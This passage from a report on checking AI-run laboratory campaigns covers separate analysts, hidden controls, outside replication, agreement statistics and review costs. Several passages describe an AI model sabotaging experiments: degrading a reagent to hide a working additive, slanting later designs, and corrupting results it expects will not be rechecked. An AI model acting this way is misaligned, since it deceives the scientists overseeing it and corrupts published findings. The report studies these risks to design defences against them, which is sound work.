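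Three organic chemists also reviewed the evidence that the product was the intended dye and agreed that it was consistent. The team then made the dye by a published method and ran it through the same instrument, where it behaved the same way as the campaign's product. This reference standard is stronger evidence than the review, because chemists who review an existing answer may be inclined to accept it, whereas a different signal from the standard would have shown that the agent was wrong.

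The second analysis was less useful for checking the weakest reactions. The agent detected dye in 18 wells, but the instrument maker's software reported it in only nine, because the peaks in the other nine were below its threshold. Half of the agent's positive readings therefore had no second figure to compare with.

Both analyses also used the same 28 wells, with only one well for each condition. As the dose of permanganate doubled from one well to the next, the agent's figures went from 30% of the best result to 78%, then down to 27% and up to 100%. The other analysis shows the same dip. A second analyst can catch a misread measurement, but only repeating the reaction would show whether the dip is real chemistry or a pipetting error.

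### When honest analysts disagree

A separate analyst will sometimes reach a different answer, and this is not evidence of sabotage. In a 2020 brain-imaging study, 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular parts of the brain, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* explains. The teams' results varied.

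This also happens outside brain imaging. Bertran and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *When AI Analysts Disagree (2026)* cites two larger examples. In one, 73 teams disagreed on whether an effect in social policy was positive or negative. In the other, the results of 164 finance teams varied by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within any single analysis.

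Agreement between AI analysts can also be misleading. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four models doing the analyses. As auditor, it rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the runs from each of the other three models. It may have been the best analyst, or it may have overlooked mistakes that it would have made itself.

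The laboratory should decide how to settle disagreements before anyone sees the data. One possible rule is:

1. If the two results differ by less than the measurement uncertainty and support the same conclusion, report both.
2. If not, each analyst runs the other's program, and they find the step where the results diverge.
3. If the approved plan settles that step, follow the plan.
4. If it does not, a third analyst who has not seen either result makes the choice.
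5. If the conclusion still depends on a choice that reasonable analysts could make either way, report it as inconclusive.

The Toronto results show how this might work. With a tolerance of 13%, the two analyses agree on seven of the eight wells that can be compared with the best one. For the eighth, one analysis gave 2.9% of the best result and the other gave 3.5%. An investigation would start with that well, but neither figure would change the conclusion that permanganate was far better. Halting the campaign over every such difference would waste a lot of time.

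The pattern of disagreements is more informative than any single one. If an honest analyst excludes ten readings for reasons unrelated to the result, some exclusions will usually make the additive look better and others will make it look worse. If each is equally likely to do either, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten favor the additive is 1 in 1,024. Ten favorable exclusions would not prove sabotage, because one mistaken rule could cause them all, but they would be a good reason to examine the analyst's other work.

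### Looking at results early

Clinical trials have long had to let someone see early results without biasing the trial. In many large trials, the patients, their doctors and the company do not know who is receiving the drug. A statistician outside the trial team holds the treatment codes and prepares interim results for a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the company. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is clearly harmful or clearly works. Otherwise, it usually tells the company only to continue.

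The committee follows statistical rules set in advance, because testing the data repeatedly makes a false success more likely. If a drug does nothing and researchers test the growing data five times, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false success, the overall risk is about 14%. Trials therefore require much stronger evidence at an early test than at the final one. A self-driving laboratory that stops a campaign as soon as a new recipe appears to beat the old one has the same problem and could use the same remedy.

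A trial committee may meet a few times a year, but a self-driving laboratory can produce results every day, so software would have to handle most of these early looks. A person or a separate model would check at the end of each round.

### Giving the designer its results

The main objection to separating analysis from design is that a closed loop cannot work if the designer never sees the results. Without them, the designer would do little better than a random search.

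The designer can see the results after they are locked. The instrument first sends its readings to the store, and the separate analyst completes the planned analysis on coded samples. The keeper then checks the hidden controls, reveals the codes and sends the designer the analysis and the raw data. The keeper should leave the hidden controls out of what the designer receives, or the designer would mistake their readings for results from the recipes they replaced.

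At Ginkgo, this order would probably have caused little delay, because analysis took far less time than incubation. The Toronto agent made decisions much more often, so waiting for a second analyst after every measurement would have been more disruptive. In a campaign like that, the agent could use its own working analysis to choose the next measurement, and a separate analyst could produce the official finding from the stored files at the end. The agent's errors might then waste measurements, but they would not go directly into the published result.

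A designer can still use locked results to slant the next round. For example, a model given results that favor the additive could assign it the worst batch of reagent. Reviewers therefore need to check how each new design treats the conditions that did well or badly in the last round.

Even when nobody tampers with the data, a loop that selects the best result will also tend to select a lucky one. Suppose 100 recipes are equally good, and the laboratory tests each four times with a scatter of 17%. The average of four readings has half that scatter, 8.5%, so the best of the 100 averages will typically look about 21% better than it really is. A perfect analyst and a secure data store would not prevent this, because every reading is genuine. The remedy is to test the winner again on fresh samples, with a new analysis plan, and to report only the new result. Ginkgo did part of this with its re-runs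 by hand. Repeating the experiment in another laboratory would also guard against faults in the original equipment and materials.

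## Cross-checks by independent laboratories

Repeating a successful recipe on the original machines can show that the first result was luck, but any fault in those machines or their materials will affect the repeat too. A second laboratory can avoid such faults if it is truly independent. The problems it can find depend on whether it remeasures the same sample, repeats the experiment, or tests the claim another way.

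### Three ways to check a result

Suppose a laboratory reports that an AI-designed recipe makes 3.0 grams of a glowing protein per litre, while the old recipe made 2.4.

| What the second laboratory does | What this can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measures part of the same sample | A faulty instrument, a misreading or altered data | Anything that went wrong before the sample was divided |
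| Repeats the protocol with its own materials | A slip in execution, a bad reagent, or records that do not match what happened | A flaw in the protocol itself |
| Tests the claim by another method | A protocol that gives the same wrong answer every time | A flaw that both methods share |

Measuring a split sample is the narrowest check. If somebody filled the tube with the wrong mixture, both laboratories will measure that mixture correctly, and their agreement won't reveal the mistake. Someone other than the executor should divide the sample, because an executor who wanted a particular result could choose which tube to send.

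Repeating the protocol can reveal many more problems than re-measuring the samples. In the earlier sabotage example, a model tested an additive with degraded reagent to make the additive appear ineffective. Re-measuring those samples would confirm the failure, but a laboratory that repeated the test with fresh reagent would find that the additive works, even if it didn't suspect sabotage or know that the original reagent was bad.

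Repeating a flawed protocol in other laboratories may not reveal the flaw. If one ingredient in the new recipe glows green by itself, every laboratory that follows the protocol will overestimate the amount of protein. Purifying the protein and weighing it would expose the error. In a partial check of this kind during the Ginkgo campaign, Smith and colleagues ran the products of one of the best recipes on a gel, which separates proteins by size, and saw the test protein. This is good evidence that the recipe makes the protein, but not that it makes the reported amount. They also tried the recipe on twelve other proteins, and six were visible on the gel.

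Testing a result with a different method can also help when repetitions disagree. The first genome-wide maps of which yeast proteins bind each other overlapped very little, which led some biologists to doubt the methods. Later teams made better maps by adding controls and confirming the pairs with other kinds of tests.

### What makes a laboratory independent

Two laboratories that share something important can make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other, so separate buildings and staff are not enough to make a cross-check independent.

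| What the laboratories share | How both could be wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reagent lots | A contaminated or mislabelled batch affects both | The second laboratory buys its own |
| Protocol files | Both machines carry out the same unit error | The second laboratory writes its own machine instructions from a readable protocol |
| Analysis code | The same bug distorts both results | A separate analyst writes a new program |
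| The AI model | The same blind spot affects how both fill gaps or explain odd readings | People or a different model do this work |
| A payer who rewards agreement | The second laboratory repeats its work until the answer matches | A fixed fee, whatever the result |

Ginkgo's staff re-ran reactions by hand instead of with robots, but much else stayed the same. They used Ginkgo's lysate and measured the product on the same plate reader, calibrated with a protein standard that Ginkgo had made. An error in the standard's stated concentration would affect every yield in the campaign.

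If the standard contained 20% less protein than its label stated, the best recipe's yield would be 2.43 grams per litre instead of 3.04, almost the same as the 2.39 that Olsen's team reported for the rival recipe. The cost would rise from $422 to about $528 per gram, and the saving would shrink from 40% to 24%. There is no sign of such an error, but the hand tests could not have revealed one. An outside laboratory could do so by using its own standard.

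A completely independent laboratory changes everything at once, so if it gets a different result, it cannot tell which change mattered. Sending it some of the original reagent along with the protocol helps, because it can repeat the experiment with its own materials first and use the original reagent only if the results disagree.

The independent laboratory should work without knowing the original result. A technician who expects 3.0 may accept a reading of 2.9 but look for a mistake after a reading of 2.2.

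### Chemical weapons inspections

Split samples have a long history in arms control, where the inspected country has a strong reason to dispute an unwelcome result. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send away. The inspected country may keep a portion or take a duplicate, and the inspectors' report must describe the laboratories' equipment and methods.

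The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out these inspections. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected country, use two for analysis on site and keep five in case outside laboratories need them. A self-driving laboratory could similarly store a few sealed portions of its important samples before discarding the rest.

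The OPCW (2026) designates a laboratory only if it is accredited, has taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and has earned three A grades, or two As and a B, in its three most recent consecutive tests. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory that does badly may lose its designation or have it suspended, and the organisation does not disclose which laboratories worked on a particular case. This secrecy presumably makes it harder for anyone to put pressure on them.

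Politics can limit the choice of laboratory. The US Senate ratified the convention on the condition that no sample collected on American soil would leave the country for analysis. Both laboratories testing such a sample would have to be in the United States, and other governments might find matching results less convincing. A company that sends samples only to its own subsidiaries has a similar problem.

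Even perfect agreement between two laboratories on what a sample contains does not show where the sample came from, so the convention also requires strict control of how people collect, handle and transport samples.

### Paying for an independent check

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays separate teams to check some of its research. These teams must be "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the organisations whose work they check.

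Drocco, Halliday and colleagues (2023), in *Efforts to enhance reproducibility in a human performance research project*, describe their work as the checking team for a four-year biology programme. Other researchers in the programme built statistical models that used biological measurements to predict who would pass various military skills tests. Each year, the checking team withheld the outcomes for 20–30% of the candidates from these researchers, then scored the researchers' predictions for those candidates.

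The team also registered the researchers' main hypotheses in advance and reviewed each dataset against a checklist. For one instrument, the team checked whether someone had calibrated it within the past day and whether the records showed an unbroken chain of custody for every sample. Drocco and colleagues report that these checks helped find experimental errors.

Holding back outcomes tests a prediction well, but it does not repeat the experiment. If everyone's blood samples sat too long before processing, the delay would affect the held-back candidates as well as the others, and the predictions might still score well. The checklist offers some protection against this because it covers how staff collected and stored the samples.

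The arrangement could suit a self-driving laboratory that sells access. A sponsor could pay the checking team directly and require the laboratory to cooperate. Drocco and colleagues note that DARPA's support helped when their checks gave the researchers extra work.

### Judging whether two results agree

Two laboratories almost never get exactly the same number, so they need a rule for deciding how large a difference matters. A common one is the Eₙ score, which Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* (2024) explains in a guide to proficiency tests. If the results are x₁ and x₂, and their expanded uncertainties are U₁ and U₂:

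Eₙ = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

An expanded uncertainty is a margin wide enough to contain the true value about 95% of the time. An Eₙ between −1 and 1 counts as agreement, and anything outside that range counts as disagreement.

Suppose the original laboratory reports 3.0 ± 0.4 grams per litre and the second reports 2.2 ± 0.5. The difference is 0.8 and the combined uncertainty is √(0.16 + 0.25), or about 0.64, so Eₙ is about 1.25. The results disagree, even though their ranges overlap between 2.6 and 2.7.

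| Original result | Second result | Eₙ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 ± 0.4 | 2.2 ± 0.5 | 1.25 | Disagree |
| 3.0 ± 0.4 | 2.2 ± 0.8 | 0.89 | Agree |
| 3.0 ± 0.4 | 2.6 ± 0.5 | 0.62 | Agree |
| 3.0 ± 0.1 | 2.8 ± 0.1 | 1.41 | Disagree |

In the second row, a laboratory can turn a disagreement into an agreement by claiming less precision. In the last row, two very precise laboratories disagree over a difference that may not matter. The zeta score is a similar measure that uses standard uncertainties instead of expanded ones. Eurachem notes that a bad zeta score can come from a wrong result, a wrong estimate of its uncertainty, or both. Laboratories should therefore state their uncertainties before they see each other's results.

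The "±" figure in a published result often should not go straight into the formula. In Ginkgo's 3.04 ± 0.30, for example, 0.30 is the standard deviation of four tubes, which measures how much the tubes varied but leaves out any error in the protein standard.

Even if nothing is wrong and both laboratories have estimated their uncertainties correctly, Eₙ will fall outside the limits about 5% of the time. A laboratory that makes 20 such comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A score within the limits does not prove agreement either. With a combined uncertainty of 0.64, the laboratories would miss a real difference of 0.64, a fifth of the original result, about half the time.

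The formula also assumes that the two laboratories' errors are unrelated. If both use a protein standard that makes every reading too high, the error largely cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Eₙ then looks excellent even though both results are wrong.

The claim in this example is that the new recipe beats the old one, so the second laboratory should test both. Suppose it gets 2.2 for the new recipe and 1.8 for the old one. Its yields are lower than the original laboratory's, perhaps because its lysate is weaker, but the new recipe still makes about 22% more protein, close to the original 25%. The result therefore supports the claim despite the lower yields, which the second laboratory could not have learned by testing only the new recipe.

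### How often published results survive

The largest repetition projects in biology have had sobering results. From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from influential cancer papers and finished about a quarter of them. Of the originally positive results, 39% were statistically significant in the same direction when repeated. The typical effect was 85% smaller than the original.

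The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative chose its experiments more systematically. Its organisers drew papers at random from Brazilian biomedical research and selected 60 experiments that each used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. They assigned each experiment to three laboratories, which received the protocol but not the original paper or its results. eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research* gave 2021 as the expected date for results, but the first version of *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* came out in April 2025.

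The laboratories completed 143 of the 180 planned repetitions. A committee that could not see the results then excluded 53, mostly because of departures from the protocol, samples that were too small, or replicates that were not truly independent. This left 90 repetitions of 45 experiments. The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined.

| What counts as a successful repetition | Experiments that passed |
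|---|---|
| The original result falls within the range that the repetitions predict for another laboratory | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| At least half of the laboratories judged it a success | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| The combined repetitions fall within the original's margin of error | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| At least half of the repetitions are significant in the same direction | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| The combined repetitions are significant in the same direction | 9 of 45 (20%) |

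The most generous figure, 44%, has the same weakness as Eₙ. When the repetitions disagree with one another, the range predicted from them is so wide that almost any original result can fall inside it. The laboratories' own judgements were also lenient, since many accepted any effect in the right direction. The strictest figures are probably too low, because results varied more in the repetitions than in the original papers, which made real effects harder to detect. Leaving out the experiments with too little statistical power raised the 20% figure to 26%.

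The drop in effect size is harder to dismiss. The combined repetitions gave a smaller effect than the original in 41 of 45 experiments. The typical difference between the groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the repetitions. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the organisers chose only statistically significant results, and chance often inflates the effects in results selected this way.

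People designed the experiments in both projects, so these rates may not apply to AI-designed ones. A self-driving laboratory can record its steps more exactly than most academic laboratories do, which should make its results easier to repeat. But it also tests thousands of recipes and reports the best, which makes lucky results more likely. None of the checks on the AI-run campaigns described earlier was a repetition by an outside laboratory. The teams at Ginkgo and Toronto tested their own results, and the A-Lab's critics worked from its published data. It therefore remains uncertain how often AI-designed results would hold up if another laboratory repeated the experiments.

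### Why a failed repetition rarely identifies the cause

When a repetition fails, the original result may have been a fluke, a mistake or a fabrication, or the second laboratory may have made a mistake. Both results may also be right, if the effect depends on a condition that differed between the laboratories. Errington (2021) explains in *Reproducibility in Cancer Biology* that a failure may mean that a finding is fragile, that it applies more narrowly than people thought, or that nobody knows the conditions it needs.

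The $422 Ginkgo recipe yielded far less in 96-well plates than in small tubes, probably because the tubes let in more oxygen. The liquid had 5 square millimetres of surface per cubic millimetre in the tubes, 3 in the 96-well plates and 1 in the 384-well plates. If a protocol specified only "a 20-microlitre reaction at 30 °C" and left out the vessel, an outside laboratory could follow it exactly in a 96-well plate and wrongly conclude that the original result was false.

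Laboratories that repeat an experiment also make mistakes and depart from the planned protocol. In the Brazilian project, 95% of repetitions departed from their protocols, often because cells or animals did not behave as expected. After the first results came out, the organisers found errors in how they had compiled the data and corrected 26 repetitions. In the cancer project, about two-thirds of the protocols needed changes after laboratory work began, even though they had been carefully written in advance.

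A failed replication is easier to interpret when several outside laboratories have repeated the experiment, because with only one, a disagreement is just one result against another. If three laboratories agree with one another but not with the original, the problem probably lies in the original. If all three disagree with one another, the protocol probably leaves out something important. The Brazilian results suggest that both happen, since the repetitions differed a good deal from one another and even more from the original.

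Good records can narrow down the cause:

- **Materials:** lot numbers, storage times and sealed portions of the important reagents and samples.
- **Execution:** the exact vessels, the machine logs, actual times and temperatures, and every deviation.
- **Measurement:** raw files, calibrations and the source of each standard.
- **Selection:** every attempt, including failures, and how the laboratory chose the result it reported.

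Records of an AI-run campaign should also cover the models. *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology* (2026) recommends recording the versions of the model, tools and code, along with plans, errors, retries and human interventions. Without the model's version, nobody could tell whether an agent reached a different conclusion in a later run by chance or because the developer had updated the model. The paper also recommends fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting how often the agent succeeds, instead of choosing the best run.

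With these records, the two laboratories can swap one element at a time. If the original reagent works in the second laboratory and the new reagent doesn't, the reagent is the likely cause. If the laboratories get different readings from the sealed portion of the original sample, they should examine the measurement first.

### Choosing which results to repeat

When a campaign tests thousands of recipes, another laboratory cannot repeat them all. The results that most deserve an independent check are surprising ones, ones that would allow further hazardous work to go ahead, and a random sample that the designer cannot predict.

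Surprising results are more likely to be false than expected ones. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If an idea had a 50% chance of being right, a positive result raises that chance to 94%. If the chance was only 5%, a positive result raises it to 46%, and a second positive result from a truly independent laboratory would raise it to 93%.

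Scientists' doubts can help a laboratory choose which findings to repeat. Before the Brazilian repetitions began, researchers predicted which ones would succeed. They were too optimistic overall, but the experiments they trusted more tended to produce stronger evidence when repeated. A laboratory could ask a few outside scientists which findings they think are least likely to hold up and repeat those.

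Results used to approve hazardous work deserve a check even when they are unsurprising. In the earlier example of the five-litre batch, the approvers relied on a small trial of how quickly the ingredient reacts. A second laboratory should repeat that trial before anyone makes the large batch. It should not repeat the hazardous step itself, because doing so would double the exposure. If even the small trial involves a dangerous organism or chemical, the second laboratory needs its own approvals, and it may be better to measure a split sample or test a harmless substitute.

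The random sample mainly protects against sabotage. A designer that knows which results the laboratory will repeat can report those honestly and corrupt the rest. The keeper of the data should therefore draw the sample after the results are locked. The required sample size can be calculated with the same arithmetic as for hidden controls. The random sample is also the only one of the three that can be used to estimate how many of the campaign's findings are false overall, since surprising results will fail more often than ordinary ones.

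The sample must include negative results. The Brazilian project repeated only positive ones, and most laboratories would do the same, because nobody builds on a recipe that failed. A model could exploit this to conceal a good additive. If the laboratory repeats only positive results, it will not detect the degraded reagent in the earlier example, however many it confirms.

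## What the checks cost in time and throughput

Repeating negative results as well as positive ones uses materials and machine time, mostly to confirm what the laboratory already believed. Every other control also uses time or resources. Reviewers and approvers spend hours reading, and equipment may stand idle while they do, although a busy shared laboratory can usually run someone else's plates. False alarms take time to investigate. In the BioPRM test, one model wrongly flagged half of the sound protocols. A reviewer that did the same with sound plates would have needlessly held up about 240 of the Ginkgo campaign's 480 plates, and clearing them at ten minutes each would have taken 40 hours.

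Hidden controls use up materials, and Smith and colleagues report that reagents and consumables, not staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. Nineteen hidden controls on each of 480 plates would fill 9,120 wells. Each Ginkgo plate had 312 wells for recipes, so the controls would take up the recipe wells of about 29 plates.

Waiting for approval can also spoil samples. At Ginkgo the lysate went in last, so a plate held after that step would already have been making protein. In Toronto, the chemists stopped their reactions after 16 hours by adding sodium thiosulfate. A check just before that step would have let the reactions run longer than planned, but one just after it would have done little harm. Laboratories should place their checks where samples can wait, such as before the lysate is added or after a reaction is stopped.

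Slower learning is the hardest effect of the checks to measure. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Gerbrand Ceder of the A-Lab says that people who wait three months for an answer do not stay engaged, and that those who get rapid answers tend to ask different questions. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, argues in the same article that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than throughput. If he is right, a day's delay matters very little to an ambitious project. It matters more in a campaign like Ginkgo's, which improved its recipes by testing thousands of them.

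### Three ways to review one campaign

A person could have reviewed the Ginkgo campaign recipe by recipe, plate by plate or round by round. The minutes in this table are assumptions.

| What the person reviews | Number | Assumed time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recipe | 29,527 | 2 minutes | 984 hours |
| Every plate | 480 | 20 minutes | 160 hours |
| Every round | 6 | 4 hours | 24 hours |

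At 40 hours a week, reviewing every recipe would occupy one person for about 25 weeks, nearly the whole six months of the campaign. Reviewing every plate would take four weeks, and reviewing every round would take three days. (The lower count of 28,008 recipes would reduce the first total to 934 hours.)

Each level of review would miss some errors. Someone reading single recipes could see that a well was overfilled, but not that all the controls were at the edge of the plate. Someone reading whole plates would see the layout and would probably catch both of the flawed plates that Ginkgo found. But 20 minutes allows only about 15 seconds for each of the 78 recipes, so that reviewer could easily miss one odd recipe or a gradual change from plate to plate.

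A person reviewing a whole round can consider the goal, the new ingredients and any change of lysate or DNA template. But the last round had 128 plates, so a four-hour review would allow less than two minutes for each, and both flawed plates might well have passed.

The largest laboratories run too many experiments for people to review every recipe. Scientific American reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. If each review took two minutes, the company would need more than 1,800 full-time reviewers.

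An AI reviewer can read everything, but its review may add nothing. In the first three rounds at Ginkgo, a second language model, acting as a principal investigator, critiqued GPT-5's designs, and the team used its scores to choose which designs to run. The best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the scores helped. Because the second model mainly ranked designs rather than looking for errors, this result is only weak evidence about protocol review, but it is a good reason to measure what a check finds before accepting the delay it causes.

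### Why queues grow so quickly

The time a plate spends waiting for review can be much longer than the review itself. If plates arrive at random, review times also vary at random, and one reviewer takes the plates in order, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to clearance:

Mean time to clearance = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of plates the reviewer can handle per day, and arrivals is the number submitted per day. The Ginkgo campaign averaged about 2.6 plates a day over six months.

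| Capacity (plates a day) | Reviewing time needed, at 20 minutes a plate | Share of capacity in use | Mean time to clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 minutes a day | 87% | 2.5 days |
| 3.5 | 70 minutes a day | 74% | 1.1 days |
| 4 | 80 minutes a day | 65% | 0.7 days |
| 5 | 100 minutes a day | 52% | 0.4 days |

Twenty more minutes of reviewing a day would cut the average delay from 2.5 days to 0.7. A reviewer who is busy 87% of the time has little time to catch up after a heavy day, so plates pile up even though the reviewer can handle the average workload.

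Resubmissions lengthen the wait. If the reviewer sends back one plate in ten and the designer corrects and resubmits it, arrivals rise from 2.6 a day to about 2.9. Each pass through the queue would then take nine days instead of 2.5 if the reviewer can handle three plates a day, but 0.9 days if the reviewer can handle four. A false alarm therefore adds much more delay when the reviewer is already near the limit.

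If work arrives faster than reviewers can check it, the queue keeps growing. The last three rounds at Ginkgo produced 238 plates in two months, or about 3.9 a day. A reviewer who could check three plates a day would have ended those two months with a backlog of about 55.

The formula is also too optimistic for plates that arrive in batches. If all 128 plates of the last round had arrived together, a reviewer handling four a day would have needed 32 days to clear them. A reviewer working on them full time could have finished in 43 hours, a little over a working week. Reserving a reviewer for the week when a round is due is better than spreading the same hours evenly over the campaign.

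Some committees cap the number of items per meeting so that a long queue doesn't make each review less careful, but the remaining items have to wait. According to UMass Dartmouth's *IBC review procedures*, the university's biosafety committee sets its cap based on how complex and urgent the items are.

### Slow batches and fast loops

A 20-minute review adds less than 2% to the time for a Ginkgo plate that incubates for 20 hours. If a measurement takes 15 minutes, as Liu and colleagues assumed in their replays, the same review before every measurement in Toronto would have more than doubled the time for each one.

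Those replays also show that sign-off could easily cancel out the time saved by using an agent. The agent usually reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order, which saved nearly two hours of instrument time. Seven 15-minute sign-offs would have taken an hour and 45 minutes, almost all of the time saved. The agent's own reasoning took much less time, 10 to 24 minutes in total for campaigns with limits of 8 to 24 injections.

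During the real campaign, the longest stretch without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 wells for measurement and analysed 16 results, which it could do because the researcher had approved the campaign's limits once, at the start. If every injection had needed a signature and nobody had been available, the agent could have submitted none of the 13. If somebody had answered each request within 20 minutes, the waits would have totalled at most 4 hours and 20 minutes, and some could have overlapped with measurements already in progress.

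This is good evidence that approval by limits saves time, but weaker evidence that it is safe. The software logged 12 refusals, all in the campaign's first 52 minutes, so the long unattended stretch did little to test the limits. The work was also among the least hazardous a laboratory does, since the samples were finished reactions waiting to be measured.

The A-Lab alerts a person only when something goes wrong. If a rack jams or an ingredient runs out at night, the robots stop, and a graduate student receives an alert and can check the cameras remotely. This takes very little human time, but it depends on the equipment detecting the problem. A mistaken X-ray analysis would not have set off such an alert.

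### How long biosafety committees take

Biosafety committees provide some of the few measurements of how long formal review takes in laboratories. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* covers its Bloomington campus from July 2023 to June 2024. The full committee handled some requests and a biosafety officer the rest.

| Request | Route | Completed | Median total time | Mean total time |
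|---|---|---|---|---|
| New project | Full committee | 10 | 57 days | 88 days |
| New project | Biosafety officer | 22 | 26 days | 36 days |
| Amendment | Full committee | 7 | 39 days | 37 days |
| Amendment | Biosafety officer | 189 | 4 days | 8 days |

The officer handled 189 of the 196 amendments, so most researchers with a small change waited only a few days. The committee presumably received the harder cases, which would explain part of the difference in speed. Its medians are also based on very few requests.

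A 57-day wait before a long campaign would disrupt a self-driving laboratory less than a 39-day wait for each amendment. If each of the five later rounds at Ginkgo had needed a full-committee amendment, the waits would have totalled 195 days, longer than the campaign. Five amendments through the officer would have taken 20 days.

Some of the delay depends on researchers rather than reviewers. At Indiana University, in the year to June 2022, new projects reached review after a median of 23 to 34 days, depending on the quarter, and approval after 53 to 59 days. Researchers probably spent part of the time between review and approval answering the committee's questions. Iowa State University says its biosafety approvals take up to four weeks on average, depending on how complete the protocol is and how efficiently the researcher answers questions.

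*Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* describes how a World Health Organization committee reviewed Ebola research. In full reviews, the committee took an average of 6.8 working days to reach its first decision, then waited another 6.8 for the researchers to reply. A laboratory may therefore save as much time by preparing complete requests as by hiring a faster reviewer.

Committees can also move faster when they prioritize a project. *Establishment of a pediatric COVID-19 biorepository* reports that a project in Massachusetts received biosafety approval within two weeks in March 2020, when the committee was prioritizing COVID-19 research. By comparison, UNC Charlotte's *IBC Review Processes* tells researchers to allow three to six weeks for work at the higher biosafety levels. Committees cannot speed up every review this way, because prioritizing one request delays others.

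### When AI-written code outpaced its reviewers

Software companies have already had to review far more AI-produced work than before. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They analysed 802 developers' 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the shared code.

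Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment about doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

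The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Much of the lost human review may have been adding little, or the damage may take longer to appear or show up in ways the study did not measure. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out other harm, since many defects and incidents do not lead to reversals. They studied one company, which had generous AI budgets and many new code repositories.

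*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in open-source AI research, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For people running fleets of AI agents, the rate was below 30%. That group's rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole gap.

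Developers disagree about the role of people in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that people must remain accountable at every step. StrongDM's rule would be much harder to defend in a laboratory, where nobody can reverse a spill and a flaw in an experiment may take a day to show up. Programmers can usually reverse a bad change, and automatic tests often find it within minutes. But the pressure on reviewers would probably be similar, so a laboratory should track how many protocols people read and how often they comment, as well as how many they approve.

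### Deciding where a check pays

A check is worth having if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

p × c × L > K

Here p is the chance of a problem, c is the chance that the check catches it in time, L is the loss avoided, and K is the full cost of the check, including delay and false alarms.

The next table applies the rule to the Ginkgo campaign. The chances of a plate problem are based on the flaws the team found. The other figures are assumptions, including $60 an hour for a reviewer's time, $1,000 for the value of a plate and $80,000 for the value of a round. The costs leave out delay and false alarms.

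| Check | Chance of a problem | Chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Average benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rule against overfilled wells | 1 in 480 | Nearly 100% | $1,000 | About $2 | A few cents |
| Person reviews one plate | 2 in 480 | 90% | $1,000 | About $4 | $20 |
| Person reviews one round | 5% | 50% | $80,000 | $2,000 | $240 |

On these figures, the software rule and the round review are worthwhile, but plate-by-plate review is not. However, the two known flaws are a minimum, and reviewing every plate would be worthwhile if more than about 2% of them, or 11 of the 480, were flawed. The laboratory may never have noticed some errors, which is another reason to measure the error rate by closely examining a random sample of plates.

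Formal review costs more. UT Austin's *IBC Policies and Procedures* lists a fee of $2,500 for an initial review by the full biosafety committee and $700 for an amendment. The university charges these fees only in certain cases, such as industry-sponsored clinical trials. If 1% of amendments hid a serious problem and the committee caught half of them, a $700 review would pay for itself if each such problem would cause a loss of more than $140,000, not counting the cost of delay.

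The rule becomes fragile when the chance of an accident (p) is tiny and the loss (L) is enormous. For example, if an accident would cause $1 billion of harm, a $1,000 check with a 50% chance of preventing it is worth $50,000 when the chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000, but only $50 when it is 1 in 10 million. Nobody is likely to know which figure is right, and a good safety record barely helps. After n runs without an accident, a laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that the chance per run is below about 3/n, which is 0.6% for 480 runs. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million runs without an accident.

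A laboratory may also underestimate the loss, because people outside it would suffer much of the harm. For steps that could seriously injure people or release something dangerous, it is safer to require the check without consulting the formula.

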